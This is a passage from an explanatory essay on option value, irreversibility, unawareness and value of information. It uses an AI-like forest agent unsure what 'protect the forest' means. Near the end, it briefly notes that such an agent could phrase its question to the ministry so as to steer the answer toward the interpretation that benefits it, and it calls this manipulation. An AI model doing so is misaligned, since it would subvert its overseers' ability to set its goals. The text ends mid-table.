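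Freeman assumed that any development at all would reveal everything, so the ideal trial would be as small as possible. But if the probability of learning equals the share of the forest cleared, a small trial will probably teach the agent nothing. The agent's best choice is then to clear about 52% of the forest, which has an expected value of about 3.25. Even this estimate is optimistic, because a community of species may not survive on half of its land.

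Often an agent can learn both by waiting and by acting. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, study a model in which information may arrive by itself, and clearing part of a resource makes it more likely to arrive. They define the *testing value* as the expected value an agent gains from being able to learn by clearing part of the resource, compared with waiting alone. When the agent loses little by preserving the resource, the chance to test leads it to preserve less, because it clears some of the resource to get information.

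When preserving the resource now means giving up a lot, an agent that can learn only by waiting would clear everything at once. An agent that can learn by clearing part of the resource surprisingly destroys less, because it keeps the rest until it sees the result.

Outside economics, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* (MichaelA, 2023) similarly suggests that risky projects in general start with a pilot that has less upside but is safer or easier to reverse. How much an agent can learn from a pilot depends on what the agent is unsure about. A trial plot shows how fast the new trees grow and which animals leave, but it reveals little about what an instruction to protect the forest meant unless the people who gave it see the plot and object.

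### Epstein's condition

The irreversibility effect can also fail when learning is free and independent of the agent's actions. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) showed when it fails. Epstein first proved that in an all-or-nothing choice, better information never makes the irreversible action more attractive, and called this result trivial. The problem is harder when the agent chooses an amount, such as how many hectares to keep.

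Let *x* be the amount the agent chooses in period 1, and let *p* stand for its beliefs after it has seen some evidence. J(*x*, *p*) is the most it can then expect to achieve. The marginal value of *x* is the amount by which J rises if *x* is slightly larger. Epstein's theorem concerns how this marginal value varies with the agent's beliefs:

- If it is a convex function of *p*, better information leads the agent to choose a larger *x*, or at least not a smaller one.
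- If it is concave, better information leads to a smaller *x*, or at least not a larger one.
- If it is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the information.

A function is convex if its graph never bends downwards. The theorem holds because better evidence spreads the agent's possible beliefs more widely around the same average. Spreading out the inputs of a convex function raises its average output, so the agent expects more from an extra unit of *x*.

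In the forest example, let *x* be the share of the forest that the agent keeps in period 1, and let *p* be its later credence in the biomass interpretation. The marginal value of keeping forest is then

β × max(0, 40*p* − 30).

Clearing has an expected value of 40*p* − 30, and the agent never has to accept less than 0, because it can leave the trees standing. The graph is therefore flat up to *p* = 0.75 and rises after that. This bend makes the graph convex and is the only source of QOV. If the agent learns nothing, *p* stays at 0.8 and the formula gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If it learns everything, *p* becomes 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and the average is 7.2.

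For the same reason, evidence is worth nothing if it can't move *p* across the bend. Suppose a survey would leave the agent's credence at either 0.76 or 0.84, with equal probability. The agent would clear the forest in both cases, and the average value would still be 1.8. Epstein found the same thing for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for highways. The planner paves less when better information is coming, but only if some of that information could change how much the planner paves later.

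With saving, however, the prospect of learning more can lead a person to keep fewer options open. Spending money is irreversible, so saving it keeps options open. Someone who will soon learn more about the return on investments has a reason to save more, so as to have more to invest when the news comes. But better information also makes this person better off in future, which is a reason to spend more now. Which effect is stronger depends on the person's relative risk aversion, α, which measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as a person gets richer. In Epstein's model, better information raises saving if α is below 1, has no effect if α is exactly 1, and lowers saving if α is above 1.

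Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) reached a similar result for a product that may turn out to be harmful, such as a fuel that warms the climate. The expectation that scientists will know more later justifies using less of the product now only if people's "prudence", or how strongly they want to save when the future is uncertain, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For people like Epstein's saver, this again means that α must be below 1.

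Despite these exceptions, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005) found in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. That unwillingness doesn't matter in the forest example, because the agent adds up units of value from different periods. It could matter to an agency that chose how many hectares to clear each year and funded itself from the proceeds.

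### When precaution is irreversible too

So far, keeping the forest has only delayed the agent. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that precautions usually have costs that nobody can recover. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. A government that keeps a ski resort out of a wilderness permanently gives up the wages and enjoyment the resort would have provided in those years. These sunk costs are a reason to delay the precaution, just as the permanence of environmental damage is a reason to delay the activity that causes it. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out both reasons, so it can be biased for or against the precaution.

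In the forest example, suppose keeping the forest standing for another year requires a firebreak, which has no other use. The agent should build it if it costs less than 5.2, the DPOV. If it costs more, the agent should clear the forest now, even though clearing is irreversible and the agent would learn the truth within a year.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, worked through a case in which the two kinds of irreversibility almost cancel out. A government can stop 300,000 tons of a pollutant from being emitted each year, at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. After ten years, the damage per ton will change permanently to either $10 or $30 a year, with equal probability. The discount rate is 4%, and 2% of the pollutant disappears naturally each year.

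The ordinary NPV of acting now is $0.5 billion, but that figure doesn't count the lost chance to save the $2 billion if the damage turns out to be low. Pindyck puts the cost of acting now instead of waiting at $1.330 billion and the benefit, from the pollution it prevents, at $1.243 billion, so waiting is better by $87 million. If only 1% of the pollutant disappears each year, the damage is harder to reverse and the benefit of acting now rises to $1.492 billion, so the government should act at once.

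More uncertainty makes delay more attractive in this case, even though the damage is long-lasting. If the later figure will be either $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, the average is the same, but waiting is better at both rates of decay. The government now risks spending $2 billion on a pollutant that turns out to be harmless. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle", because learning that the pollutant is harmless would be good for everyone but would mean the money had been wasted.

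Economists have applied this reasoning mainly to climate change, with mixed results. Pindyck reviewed several studies in which the sunk cost of cutting emissions outweighed the permanence of the warming, which favours cutting slowly. One reason was that governments could always cut emissions a little further later. Studies that allow for a catastrophe can favour stricter and earlier cuts, but only if the risk of catastrophe rises strongly with the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. The catastrophes in these studies were also mostly assumed rather than inferred from data. In 2006 Pindyck concluded that research had not yet shown whether slower or earlier cuts were right.

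Both kinds of irreversibility matter only if there is uncertainty. If the agent in the forest example were certain that the biomass interpretation was right, it could clear the forest and never want it back.

### What an argument from option value needs

Option value justifies delay only if the agent thinks it might learn something relevant. If its ignorance can't be resolved, it gains nothing by waiting, as the OECD chapter notes. But even a small chance of learning can be enough. If the probability of full learning is λ, waiting in the forest example is worth 1.8 + 5.4λ, which is more than 2 once λ exceeds about 0.04. A 4% chance justifies the wait because the loss the agent might avoid is so large and a year's delay sacrifices so little. An agent that expects imperfect evidence needs a more detailed calculation.

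Delay can also be worthwhile without any learning, if the action will improve. MichaelA counts this as the only other reason for delay. If better seedlings raised next year's gain under the biomass interpretation from 10 to 12, SOV alone would be 3.24, and the agent should wait even if it expected to learn nothing.

The choice must also still be available after the delay. MichaelA warns that people often say "we can still do it later" without checking, and that waiting can mean missing the one moment when an action was possible. The agent's nursery stock might die, its permit to clear might expire, or a rival might take the land. Suppose the agent keeps the forest, at a value of 0, if it loses the chance to clear it. Then, even if the agent is certain to learn which interpretation is right by waiting, waiting is worth more than clearing now only if the probability that it can still clear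 the forest later is above 2/7.2, or about 0.28.

Finally, the agent has to use what it learns. A department that has already hired the contractors may clear the forest next year whatever the evidence shows. Learning is then worth nothing, and the department would do slightly better to clear the forest today, for a value of 2 instead of 1.8.

These weaknesses compound. If the choice survives with probability *s*, the agent learns the truth with probability λ, and it acts on the truth with probability *u*, and if these probabilities are independent, waiting is worth

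*s* × (1.8 + 5.4 × λ × *u*).

If all three probabilities are 0.6, waiting is worth about 2.25, and the agent should still wait. If they are all 0.5, waiting is worth about 1.58, and the agent should clear the forest now.

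## Valuing options when the possible interpretations cannot be listed

The forest calculations, including the quasi-option value of 5.4, use two interpretations with a credence for each. An agent whose ontology is about to change may be unable to list the possible interpretations. An eighteenth-century forester managing land for timber could not have given a credence to the idea that protecting a forest means protecting a store of carbon, because nobody had thought of it.

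Economists can work in the opposite direction, using an agent's preferences between sets of options to learn about the possibilities the agent has in mind.

### Kreps's theorem

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied an agent that first chooses a menu, meaning a set of options, and later picks one option from it. For example, a person might choose a restaurant today for a dinner that is months away. Write A ≽ B if the agent finds menu A at least as good as menu B, A ∼ B if it finds them equally good, and A ∪ B for the menu that combines the two. Kreps assumed that the agent can rank all menus consistently, and that its ranking meets two conditions:

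- A larger menu is never worse. If A contains every option in B, then A ≽ B.
- If adding some options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a longer version of that menu brings no benefit either. If A ∼ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C.

An agent that knew exactly what it would want later would judge each menu by its best item, so combining two menus would never produce something better than both. Someone who prefers a menu of steak and salad to either dish alone must therefore be unsure what they will want. Kreps proved that any ranking that meets the two conditions can be written as

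V(A) = Σ max U(*b*, *s*),

where the maximum is over the options *b* in the menu and the sum is over *subjective states* *s*. Each subjective state is a possible future taste. U(*b*, *s*) is the worth of option *b* in that state, with any weight for the state's probability already included. The agent ranks menus as if it will find out which state is the true one and then take the best item. Kreps did not assume these states. He derived them from the ranking.

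In the forest example, suppose the agent has a third option, which is to thin the forest by felling some old trees and planting fast-growing ones in the gaps. Thinning is worth +5 under the biomass interpretation and −5 under the species interpretation. Multiplying each value by the credence in its interpretation gives these figures:

| Option | Biomass state | Species state | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
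| Clear and replant | 8 | −6 | 2 |
| Thin | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Keep the forest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that has to commit to one option today should thin the forest. But thinning is a compromise, and an agent that will learn the right interpretation before it chooses has no use for one. A menu of clearing and keeping is worth 8 + 0 = 8, and adding thinning leaves it at 8. A menu of clearing and thinning is worth only 7, and one of thinning and keeping only 4.

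Suppose a forestry agency pays to keep a thinning crew, even though it will still be able to clear the forest or keep it. The two columns in the table can't explain this. By Kreps's theorem, if the agency's ranking meets the conditions, the agency acts as if there were at least one more state, in which thinning is the best option. The agency doesn't need to be able to say what that state is.

The theorem can't supply missing credences, however. A second agency might have a credence of 0.5 in each interpretation, and value clearing at +16 and thinning at +8 under the biomass interpretation, and at −12 and −2 under the species interpretation. Its table would be identical to the first agency's, so the two agencies would rank every menu the same way. Sadowski (2013) points out in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that standard representations cannot separate beliefs from tastes. He tries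 to recover beliefs by letting the ranking of menus depend on objective facts about the world.

### Contingencies that an agent cannot describe

In 1992 Kreps reinterpreted his theorem as a model of an agent that knows it has failed to foresee some events. The agent can't name those events, but it can allow for the possibility that they will change which option it wants.

Different sets of states can explain the same ranking, which is a difficulty for this reading. Suppose an agent always prefers a longer menu of the dishes *a*, *b* and *c*. It may have three possible future tastes, each valuing a different dish at 2 and the other two at 1. Summed across these tastes, menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6. Its three possible tastes could instead rank the dishes *a*-*c*-*b*, *b*-*a*-*c* and *c*-*b*-*a*, with values of 2, 1 and 0. The menus are then worth 3, 5 and 6. Both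 explanations rank menus by length, but they have no future taste in common.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this by allowing lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu offers a choice between dish *a* and a lottery with an even chance of *b* or *c*, and a waiter adds a second lottery with an even chance of *a* or *b*. Under the first explanation, the menu is worth 5 with or without the addition. Under the second, its value rises from 4.5 to 5, because an agent that likes *b* best and *a* second best would choose the new lottery. So whether the agent cares about the addition shows which explanation is wrong.

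Dekel and colleagues proved that if the agent's later choices follow standard expected utility theory, its ranking of menus determines an essentially unique set of subjective states. Besides consistency and continuity, the main condition is that the agent neither gains nor loses from being able to randomise among the items on a menu. A stronger condition makes the value of a menu a weighted sum over states, as in Kreps's formula.

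This result justifies treating an agent with orderly preferences as if it had a definite list of possible future tastes, even if it can't describe the events that would produce them. Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether the agent really foresees those tastes. Their result doesn't give probabilities for them, although they sketch a way to find these if the agent also cares about something whose value is the same in every state, such as money.

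Kreps's first condition assumes that flexibility is valuable, so the theorem doesn't prove it. Dekel and colleagues drop this condition for most of their analysis, so their results also cover an agent that wants a shorter menu to avoid temptation. A forestry agency that expects timber companies to pressure its future managers might want to give up the power to clear the land, and the theory can describe that agency too, by giving some states negative weights in the weighted sum. Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, relaxed both of Kreps's conditions and still derived an additive formula. An agent's preferences fitting such a formula is therefore not a reason to keep options open.

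The states recovered from a ranking can also differ from the ones the agent will meet. Ahn and Sarver (2013) studied choices of menus together with the later choices from them. They identified the conditions under which an agent correctly anticipates its future choices, and those under which it completely overlooks some states. An agency that had only thought about timber could rank its menus consistently and still give up the only land where a rare beetle lives. Dekel and colleagues also assumed that the agent knows every action open to it. They considered relaxing this assumption the most interesting direction for further work, since part of being surprised is failing to see what one could do.

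### Counting options

An agent without a list of states might try simply to keep as many options as possible. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed where this idea comes from. They were interested in how much freedom a menu offers, and they proposed three axioms, which Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, states in symbols:

1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom: {*x*} ∼ {*y*}.
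2. Two options offer more freedom than one: {*x*, *y*} ≻ {*x*}, where ≻ means "offers more freedom than".
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare: A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {*z*} ≽ B ∪ {*z*}.

Together these axioms imply that the agent ranks menus by size. Since {*a*} ∼ {*b*}, adding *c* to both gives {*a*, *c*} ∼ {*b*, *c*}. Since {*c*} ∼ {*d*}, adding *b* to both gives {*b*, *c*} ∼ {*b*, *d*}. So {*a*, *c*} ∼ {*b*, *d*}, and in the same way all pairs rank equally. Adding a new option to both sides of the second axiom puts menus of three above menus of two, and so on.

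Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle". It ranks a choice among ten plantations that differ only in row spacing above a choice between one plantation and the old forest. This happens because the third axiom treats adding a plantation with slightly wider rows the same for every menu, though it does little for someone who already has a plantation on the menu and a lot for someone who only has the old forest. With the figures in the table, Kreps's formula reverses the ranking. The ten plantations together are worth about 8 − 6 = 2, and the plantation and the old forest together are worth 8.

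Counting options isn't a neutral way to handle ignorance. The agent with the three dishes ranks menus by length and still satisfies Kreps's conditions, because each dish is its favourite in some state. Someone who counts ten plantations as ten options is acting as if each row spacing might turn out to be what protecting the forest meant, and as if these possibilities mattered equally.

Later economists tried to correct for similarity. Ryan describes a rule that Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000, which counts groups of similar options instead of single options. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, treated options as points in space and took account of the range they span, so an option between existing ones adds nothing to that range. Both approaches need someone to decide which options are similar, which depends on the interpretation. A plantation and an old forest with the same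 mass of wood are alike under the biomass interpretation but very different under the species interpretation.

*Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) describes another rule from Pattanaik and Xu, which counts only the options that some reasonable person would consider best. If the two interpretations are the only reasonable views, this rule counts clearing and keeping but not thinning. But it requires a list of possible preferences, which the agent was trying to do without. Attainable utility preservation, the method Turner defended against Armstrong, can use randomly generated goals instead of such a list.

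Barberà and colleagues also distinguish wanting flexibility from valuing freedom for its own sake. Someone who values freedom itself may prefer a longer menu even when they know what they will choose. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* uses an impossibility theorem to argue that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. That dispute doesn't affect the forest agent, which wants options only for what it may later do with them.

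### Interpretations that nobody has thought of

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could take that possibility into account in its decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. They imagine a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. The conservationist considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but not whether it might eat native plants instead. In Australia in the 1920s the moth did destroy the cactus, but some similar introductions ended badly.

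An agent can often predict that it will become aware of new possibilities, even though it can't predict what they will be. Steele and Stefánsson argue that an agent can reason about this with only modest changes to standard Bayesian theory. Expecting to become more aware gives the forest agent a reason to wait, even if it expects no evidence about the two interpretations it knows, and a reason to keep a thinning crew that neither interpretation requires.

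The waiting agent in the previous calculations is merely uncertain, so it would lose nothing by signing a contract today to clear the forest if the biomass interpretation proves right and keep it otherwise. Piermont (2017), in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, shows that an agent that knows it is unaware of some options may refuse to commit even to a conditional plan like this, a refusal that uncertainty alone can't explain.

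The same ignorance also threatens the case for waiting. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) extends expected value to include possibilities that people haven't conceived of, and argues that the resulting values are too imprecise to compare. The argument applies to anyone who tries to give weight to all the consequences of an action, however distant. DiGiovanni restated it in *Cluelessness* (2026) and invited critiques. One reply, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, quotes the argument's empirical premise that people understand the possible consequences of any two actions so coarsely that the actions' expected values are incomparable. DiGiovanni concludes that, as far as consequences go, nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other.

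If this is right, it applies to waiting too. Keeping the forest may have effects that nobody has imagined, and some of them may be terrible. Assuming that the unknown effects of waiting and of clearing cancel out doesn't help, because not knowing which are worse is no reason to think they are equal.

The argument is still debated, and Tremlett and Aldred (2026) announced an essay competition offering up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that the most radical readings of the thesis are implausible and that DiGiovanni didn't specify whose understanding is so coarse. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* proposes that people are unaware of possibilities because they haven't had time to work out the implications of what they already know. On this view, they could estimate how much they are missing and deliberate until the probability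 of a surprise is as low as they like. Chess engines do something similar, but they are given all the rules, while the diamond-making program could not have discovered neutrons by any amount of reasoning about carbon bonds.

The forest agent has a better reply. Under any interpretation, including one nobody has thought of, adding options to a menu never makes its best item worse. So if waiting preserved everything that clearing would make possible, it could never turn out worse than clearing, provided the agent chose well afterwards. In practice, waiting preserves almost everything, but an agent that clears now will have a one-year-old plantation next year, and an agent that waits won't. Under some unimagined interpretation, that missing year could be a serious loss.

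The agent can calculate how costly it would have to be. With the two known interpretations and full learning, waiting is better than clearing by 5.2. Let *u* be the probability that the right interpretation is one the agent hasn't thought of, and let *L* be the average amount by which clearing now would beat waiting in that case. If the two known interpretations keep their relative credences, waiting is still better as long as

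(1 − *u*) × 5.2 > *u* × *L*.

If *u* is 0.1, the agent should wait unless *L* is above 46.8, which is more than one and a half times the loss of the entire community of species. If *u* is 0.5, the threshold falls to 5.2. The agent can decide without exact figures if it has good reason to think that *L* is above or below the threshold for *u*.

DiGiovanni could answer that nobody has such a reason. That is hard to dispute in the case of someone who cares about every consequence for everyone, because nothing limits how large *L* might be. The forest agent is better placed, because an unknown interpretation of "protect the forest" is still an interpretation of that instruction, and few such interpretations could make it a disaster to leave the trees standing for one more year. Keeping options open is robust for this agent only to the extent that its goal is narrow, and it has to judge that narrowness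 with its current ontology.

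## Whether evidence can show which interpretation is correct

Most of the calculations so far assumed that after one year the forest agent would know which interpretation was right. In practice, it needs evidence to know this, and that evidence may be unreliable or may never come.

### What a piece of evidence is worth

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) explains the value of information with the case of Jonny, who sells ice cream. He has fifty cones, makes $1 on each one he sells, and can reserve a stall by the beach for $10. He will sell all the cones if tomorrow is sunny and none if it rains. He thinks sun and rain are equally likely, so reserving the stall has an expected value of 0.5 × $40 − 0.5 × $10 = $15, and he should reserve it.

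Now suppose Jonny can first find out for certain what the weather will be. If he hears that it will be sunny, he does what he was going to do anyway. If he hears that it will rain, he saves the $10. His expected profit rises to 0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × $0 = $20, so he should pay up to $5 for the information. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time would raise his expected profit only to $17.50, so that forecast is worth $2.50, half as much.

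The *value of information* is the expected result of choosing after learning something, minus the expected result of choosing without it. It is zero if nothing Jonny might hear would change what he does, for example if he could sell forty cones even in the rain. In the 1960s I. J. Good proved that it is never negative for an agent that maximises expected utility and gets the information free. Whatever evidence *e* arrives, the best action given *e* has at least as high an expected value as the action the agent would have taken without it. Averaging over everything the agent might observe gives

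Σ P(*e*) · max E[*u* | *a*, *e*] ≥ max E[*u* | *a*],

where each maximum is over the available actions *a*.

In the forest example, perfect evidence raises the expected value from 2 to 0.8 × 10 = 8, ignoring any losses from delay. Real evidence is more like Jonny's forecaster. Suppose the agent will receive a report that has the same probability of naming the right interpretation whichever one is right.

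| Accuracy of the report | Credence in biomass if the report names biomass | Credence in biomass if the report names species | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 55% | 0.83 | 0.77 | 2 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.50 | 5.2 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 8 |

With an accuracy of 80%, the report correctly names biomass with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and wrongly names it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The agent clears the forest only if the report names biomass, so its expected value is 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 30 = 5.2. At 50% accuracy, the report is equally likely to name biomass under both interpretations, so it adds no expected value. At 55%, the report is evidence, but it is too weak to bring the agent's credence below 0.75, so it adds no expected value either.

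How far evidence shifts the odds depends on how much more likely it is under one interpretation than under the other. Observations that are equally likely under both leave the odds unchanged, however many there are. The agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of biomass and should clear the forest unless they fall below 3 to 1. An observation can therefore change its decision only if it is more than 4/3 times as likely under the species interpretation as under the biomass interpretation.

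### Evidence about values

MacAskill and colleagues take the calculation from Jonny's case, where the uncertainty is about the weather, and apply it to uncertainty about what is good. They use the term *moral information* for anything, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition, that ought to change a person's confidence in some fundamental moral claim.

In one of their cases, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. Spending it on bed nets against malaria would provide 100,000 extra years of healthy human life, at $100 each. Spending it on campaigns against cages for laying hens would move 380 million hens out of cages. The head is 99% sure that moving hens out of cages has no moral value, and thinks there is a 1% chance that each hen moved is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaigns then have an expected value of 38,000 healthy human years, so the bed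 nets are the better choice.

Learning the moral truth has a 1% chance of changing the decision. If it did, the money would achieve the equivalent of 3.8 million years instead of 100,000. Perfect moral information is therefore worth 0.01 × 3.7 million = 37,000 years, or $3.7 million. If the head can only read the philosophical literature, and believes that the majority view among philosophers is right on such questions 90% of the time, the reading is worth about $2.3 million. At 75% it is worth about $300,000, and at 70% nothing, because the head would buy bed nets whatever the philosophers concluded.

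These sums depend on an assumption about scale. The calculation holds the value of a human year constant, so the uncertainty is about whether hens are worth more than most people think. But someone could also come to believe that humans and hens are closer in value because humans matter less. MacAskill and colleagues accept both ways of comparing moral views in a similar case about eating meat. If every figure in the column for the view on which hens matter were a hundred times smaller, perfect information would be worth only $37,000. The forest agent's figure of −30 has the same weakness. If it were −3, perfect evidence would add 0.6 to the agent's expected value instead of 6.

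### Where the evidence could come from

Facts about the forest are the easiest to collect, but most of them are not evidence about which interpretation is right. A survey of the beetles in the old forest will find the same beetles whether the instruction was about wood or about species. Such facts can still change how much is at stake. Suppose a soil study will show that replanting yields a gain of either 0 or 20 under the biomass interpretation, with equal probability. If the gain is 0, the agent keeps the forest and no longer needs to settle the interpretation, because keeping the forest is at least as good under both. If the gain is 20, clearing is worth 0.8 × 20 − 6 = 10. The study therefore raises the expected value from 2 to 5 without changing the credences.

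The agent can learn more about the interpretation itself from the people who set the goal. It might ask them, read the minutes of the meeting where they wrote the instruction, or look at how they have treated other forests. Facts about the land can also be evidence. If the forest had no usable timber when a ministry ordered its protection, the ministry was probably not thinking of timber.

The agent can also reflect, by working through arguments about what makes a forest worth protecting. Reflection has no published accuracy rate, but MacAskill and colleagues suggest estimating one from experience. People who have spent months studying a moral question can count how often they changed their minds and judge how much better their decisions are now. MacAskill and colleagues report Christian Tarsney's objection that these changes may only show overconfidence in each new argument. They reply that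 overconfidence, conformity and self-interest also stop people from changing their minds when they should.

### What behaviour reveals

People often can't explain what they want, so one approach is to infer it from what they do. In machine learning this is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. A program observes someone's behaviour and looks for the *reward function* that the person seems to be trying to maximise. A reward function assigns numerical scores to situations and actions.

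Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an observer can't identify a person's reward function from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* *p*, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and error. The observer sees only the behaviour π = *p*(R). For any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function, because one possible planner produces π from every reward function.

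Even an observer who can predict everything a person will do in every situation can't tell from behavior alone which interpretation is correct. Suppose a forestry ministry has left an old forest standing for fifty years. It may want to protect the species there and be good at it, it may have no goal and be following a routine, or it may want the forest gone and be thoroughly incompetent. An observer who makes no assumptions can't avoid the risk by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, for every way of acting, there is some reward function under which the loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

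When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann, who measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, argue that this fails for interpretations of an agent's values. "The ministry wants to do exactly what it does" is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself, while a reasonable account of human goals has to include a great deal about human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds only two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goal from its exact opposite.

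It is only a conjecture that the reasonable account is longer than the degenerate ones. A complex explanation can still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour, and one could argue similarly against using simplicity to find the laws of physics, since "these events happen" is also a law of a sort. But even if this objection is right, simplicity can't distinguish the true pair from the reversed one, which is about as simple.

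How accurate the forest agent's evidence is depends on how rational it assumes the ministry to be. Suppose the ministry once refused an offer to replace another old forest with a plantation. If the agent assumes that the ministry's choices serve its goal 80% of the time, the refusal is 80% accurate evidence for the species interpretation, and the agent's credence in biomass falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If it assumes that they serve its goal only 20% of the time, the same refusal raises that credence to 0.94. More refusals wouldn't show which assumption is right, because a ministry that wants species and usually acts on that goal would make the same choices as one that wants wood and usually acts against it.

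Even with a model of how people choose, some reward functions cannot be told apart. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identified which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a source of data as a function *f* that turns the true reward function into observations. If *f*(R₁) = *f*(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂. This ambiguity is harmless if R₁ and R₂ lead to the same decision, so an agent often needs to know much less than the whole reward function. The forest agent, for example, only needs to know whether to clear the forest.

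Their results show that, surprisingly, mistakes can make people's answers more informative. Suppose people compare two courses of events and say which is better. If they never make mistakes, their answers mainly reveal an order of preference. If they make more mistakes when the two are close in value, and the observer knows exactly how the chance of a mistake depends on the difference, the mistakes also reveal how much better one is than the other. The forest agent needs to know the size of the difference, because its decision depends on whether the loss under the species interpretation is 30 or 3.

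More worryingly, Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of data sources, what an agent learns in one environment may place no limit on the values of actions whose effects differ in another. Suppose the ministry often uses a planting method that produces a wood-rich stand half the time and a species-rich stand half the time. It may value the two outcomes at 10 and 0, at 0 and 10, or at 5 and 5. All three give an average of 5, so they lead to the same behaviour. If a new method always produces the wood-rich stand, it is worth 10, 0 or 5, and the record doesn't show which. The proof depends on letting rewards vary with the outcome of an action, as they do here.

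This limits what the forest agent can learn from the past. As long as keeping old forests served both wood and species, decisions to keep them were equally likely under both interpretations. The agent can learn more from cases where the two goals conflicted, like the refused plantation. Skalse and colleagues similarly found that most sources of data leave much the same ambiguities within a single environment, and they recommend combining data from several environments. Two papers from 2024 develop the same framework. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* considers people whose preference between two future rewards can change as time passes, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also deals with observers whose model of human choice is wrong.

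Inferring goals may still be possible, since people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few of these, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer goals. They think one promising method is to start by assuming that people are rational apart from random errors, and then adjust to fit systematic ones. The forest agent may need only the assumption that ministries don't usually do the opposite of what they want. Almost everyone would accept this modest assumption, but the agent can't get it from the ministry's record.

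### When no fact settles the question

The people who gave the instruction may never have had a view on wood and species. If their ontology contained only "forest" and "not forest", neither the minutes of their meeting nor a perfect model of their minds at the time will contain the answer, so someone has to decide, as with carbon-14 and the diamond-making program.

The agent can still ask the ministry, which will then make up its mind. The agent's credence of 0.8 becomes a forecast of that decision. This is like Jonny's weather forecast in most respects, except that the agent may be able to change the outcome it is forecasting. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that something as trivial as the order of questions affects how people assess their own values. An agent that treats whatever answer it gets as correct will gain 10 if the ministry chooses biomass and 0 if it chooses species,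 so it has a reason to ask in whatever way makes "biomass" more likely.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent may be manipulating people if it pushes them into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own reward function. This test needs a reward function that exists before the conversation, which is missing here. A simpler safeguard is for someone with nothing to gain from the answer to write the question.

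If nobody will ever decide between the interpretations, the agent has nothing to wait for. The credences then serve as weights for how much each interpretation should count, and the agent should compromise by thinning the forest, just as it should if it had to commit today.

### Should an uncertain agent ask?

Whether free information about the right interpretation is worth having depends on how the agent combines the views it is unsure about. Good's theorem seems to guarantee that it is, but *The Value of Normative Information* (Jeffrey Sanford Russell, 2021) shows that some natural ways of combining those views imply that the agent should not ask.

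In Russell's example, Rita can keep a sticker worth 32 to her or give it up for an even chance of a coffee mug worth 96. She is unsure how to treat risk and gives a probability of one half to each of two rules. The first is ordinary expected utility, under which the gamble is worth 48. The second is a risk-averse rule, which starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. Under this rule the gamble is worth 0 + (1/2)² × 96 = 24, so she should keep the sticker.

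An oracle offers to tell Rita, for free, which rule is correct. If she asks, she will gamble when the answer is ordinary expected utility and keep the sticker when it is the risk-averse rule. This gives her a 1/4 chance of getting 96, a 1/4 chance of 0, and a 1/2 chance of 32. Asking is worth 40 under ordinary expected utility and (3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64 = 22 under the risk-averse rule.

| Option | Expected utility | Risk-averse rule | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected conditional choiceworthiness |
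|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
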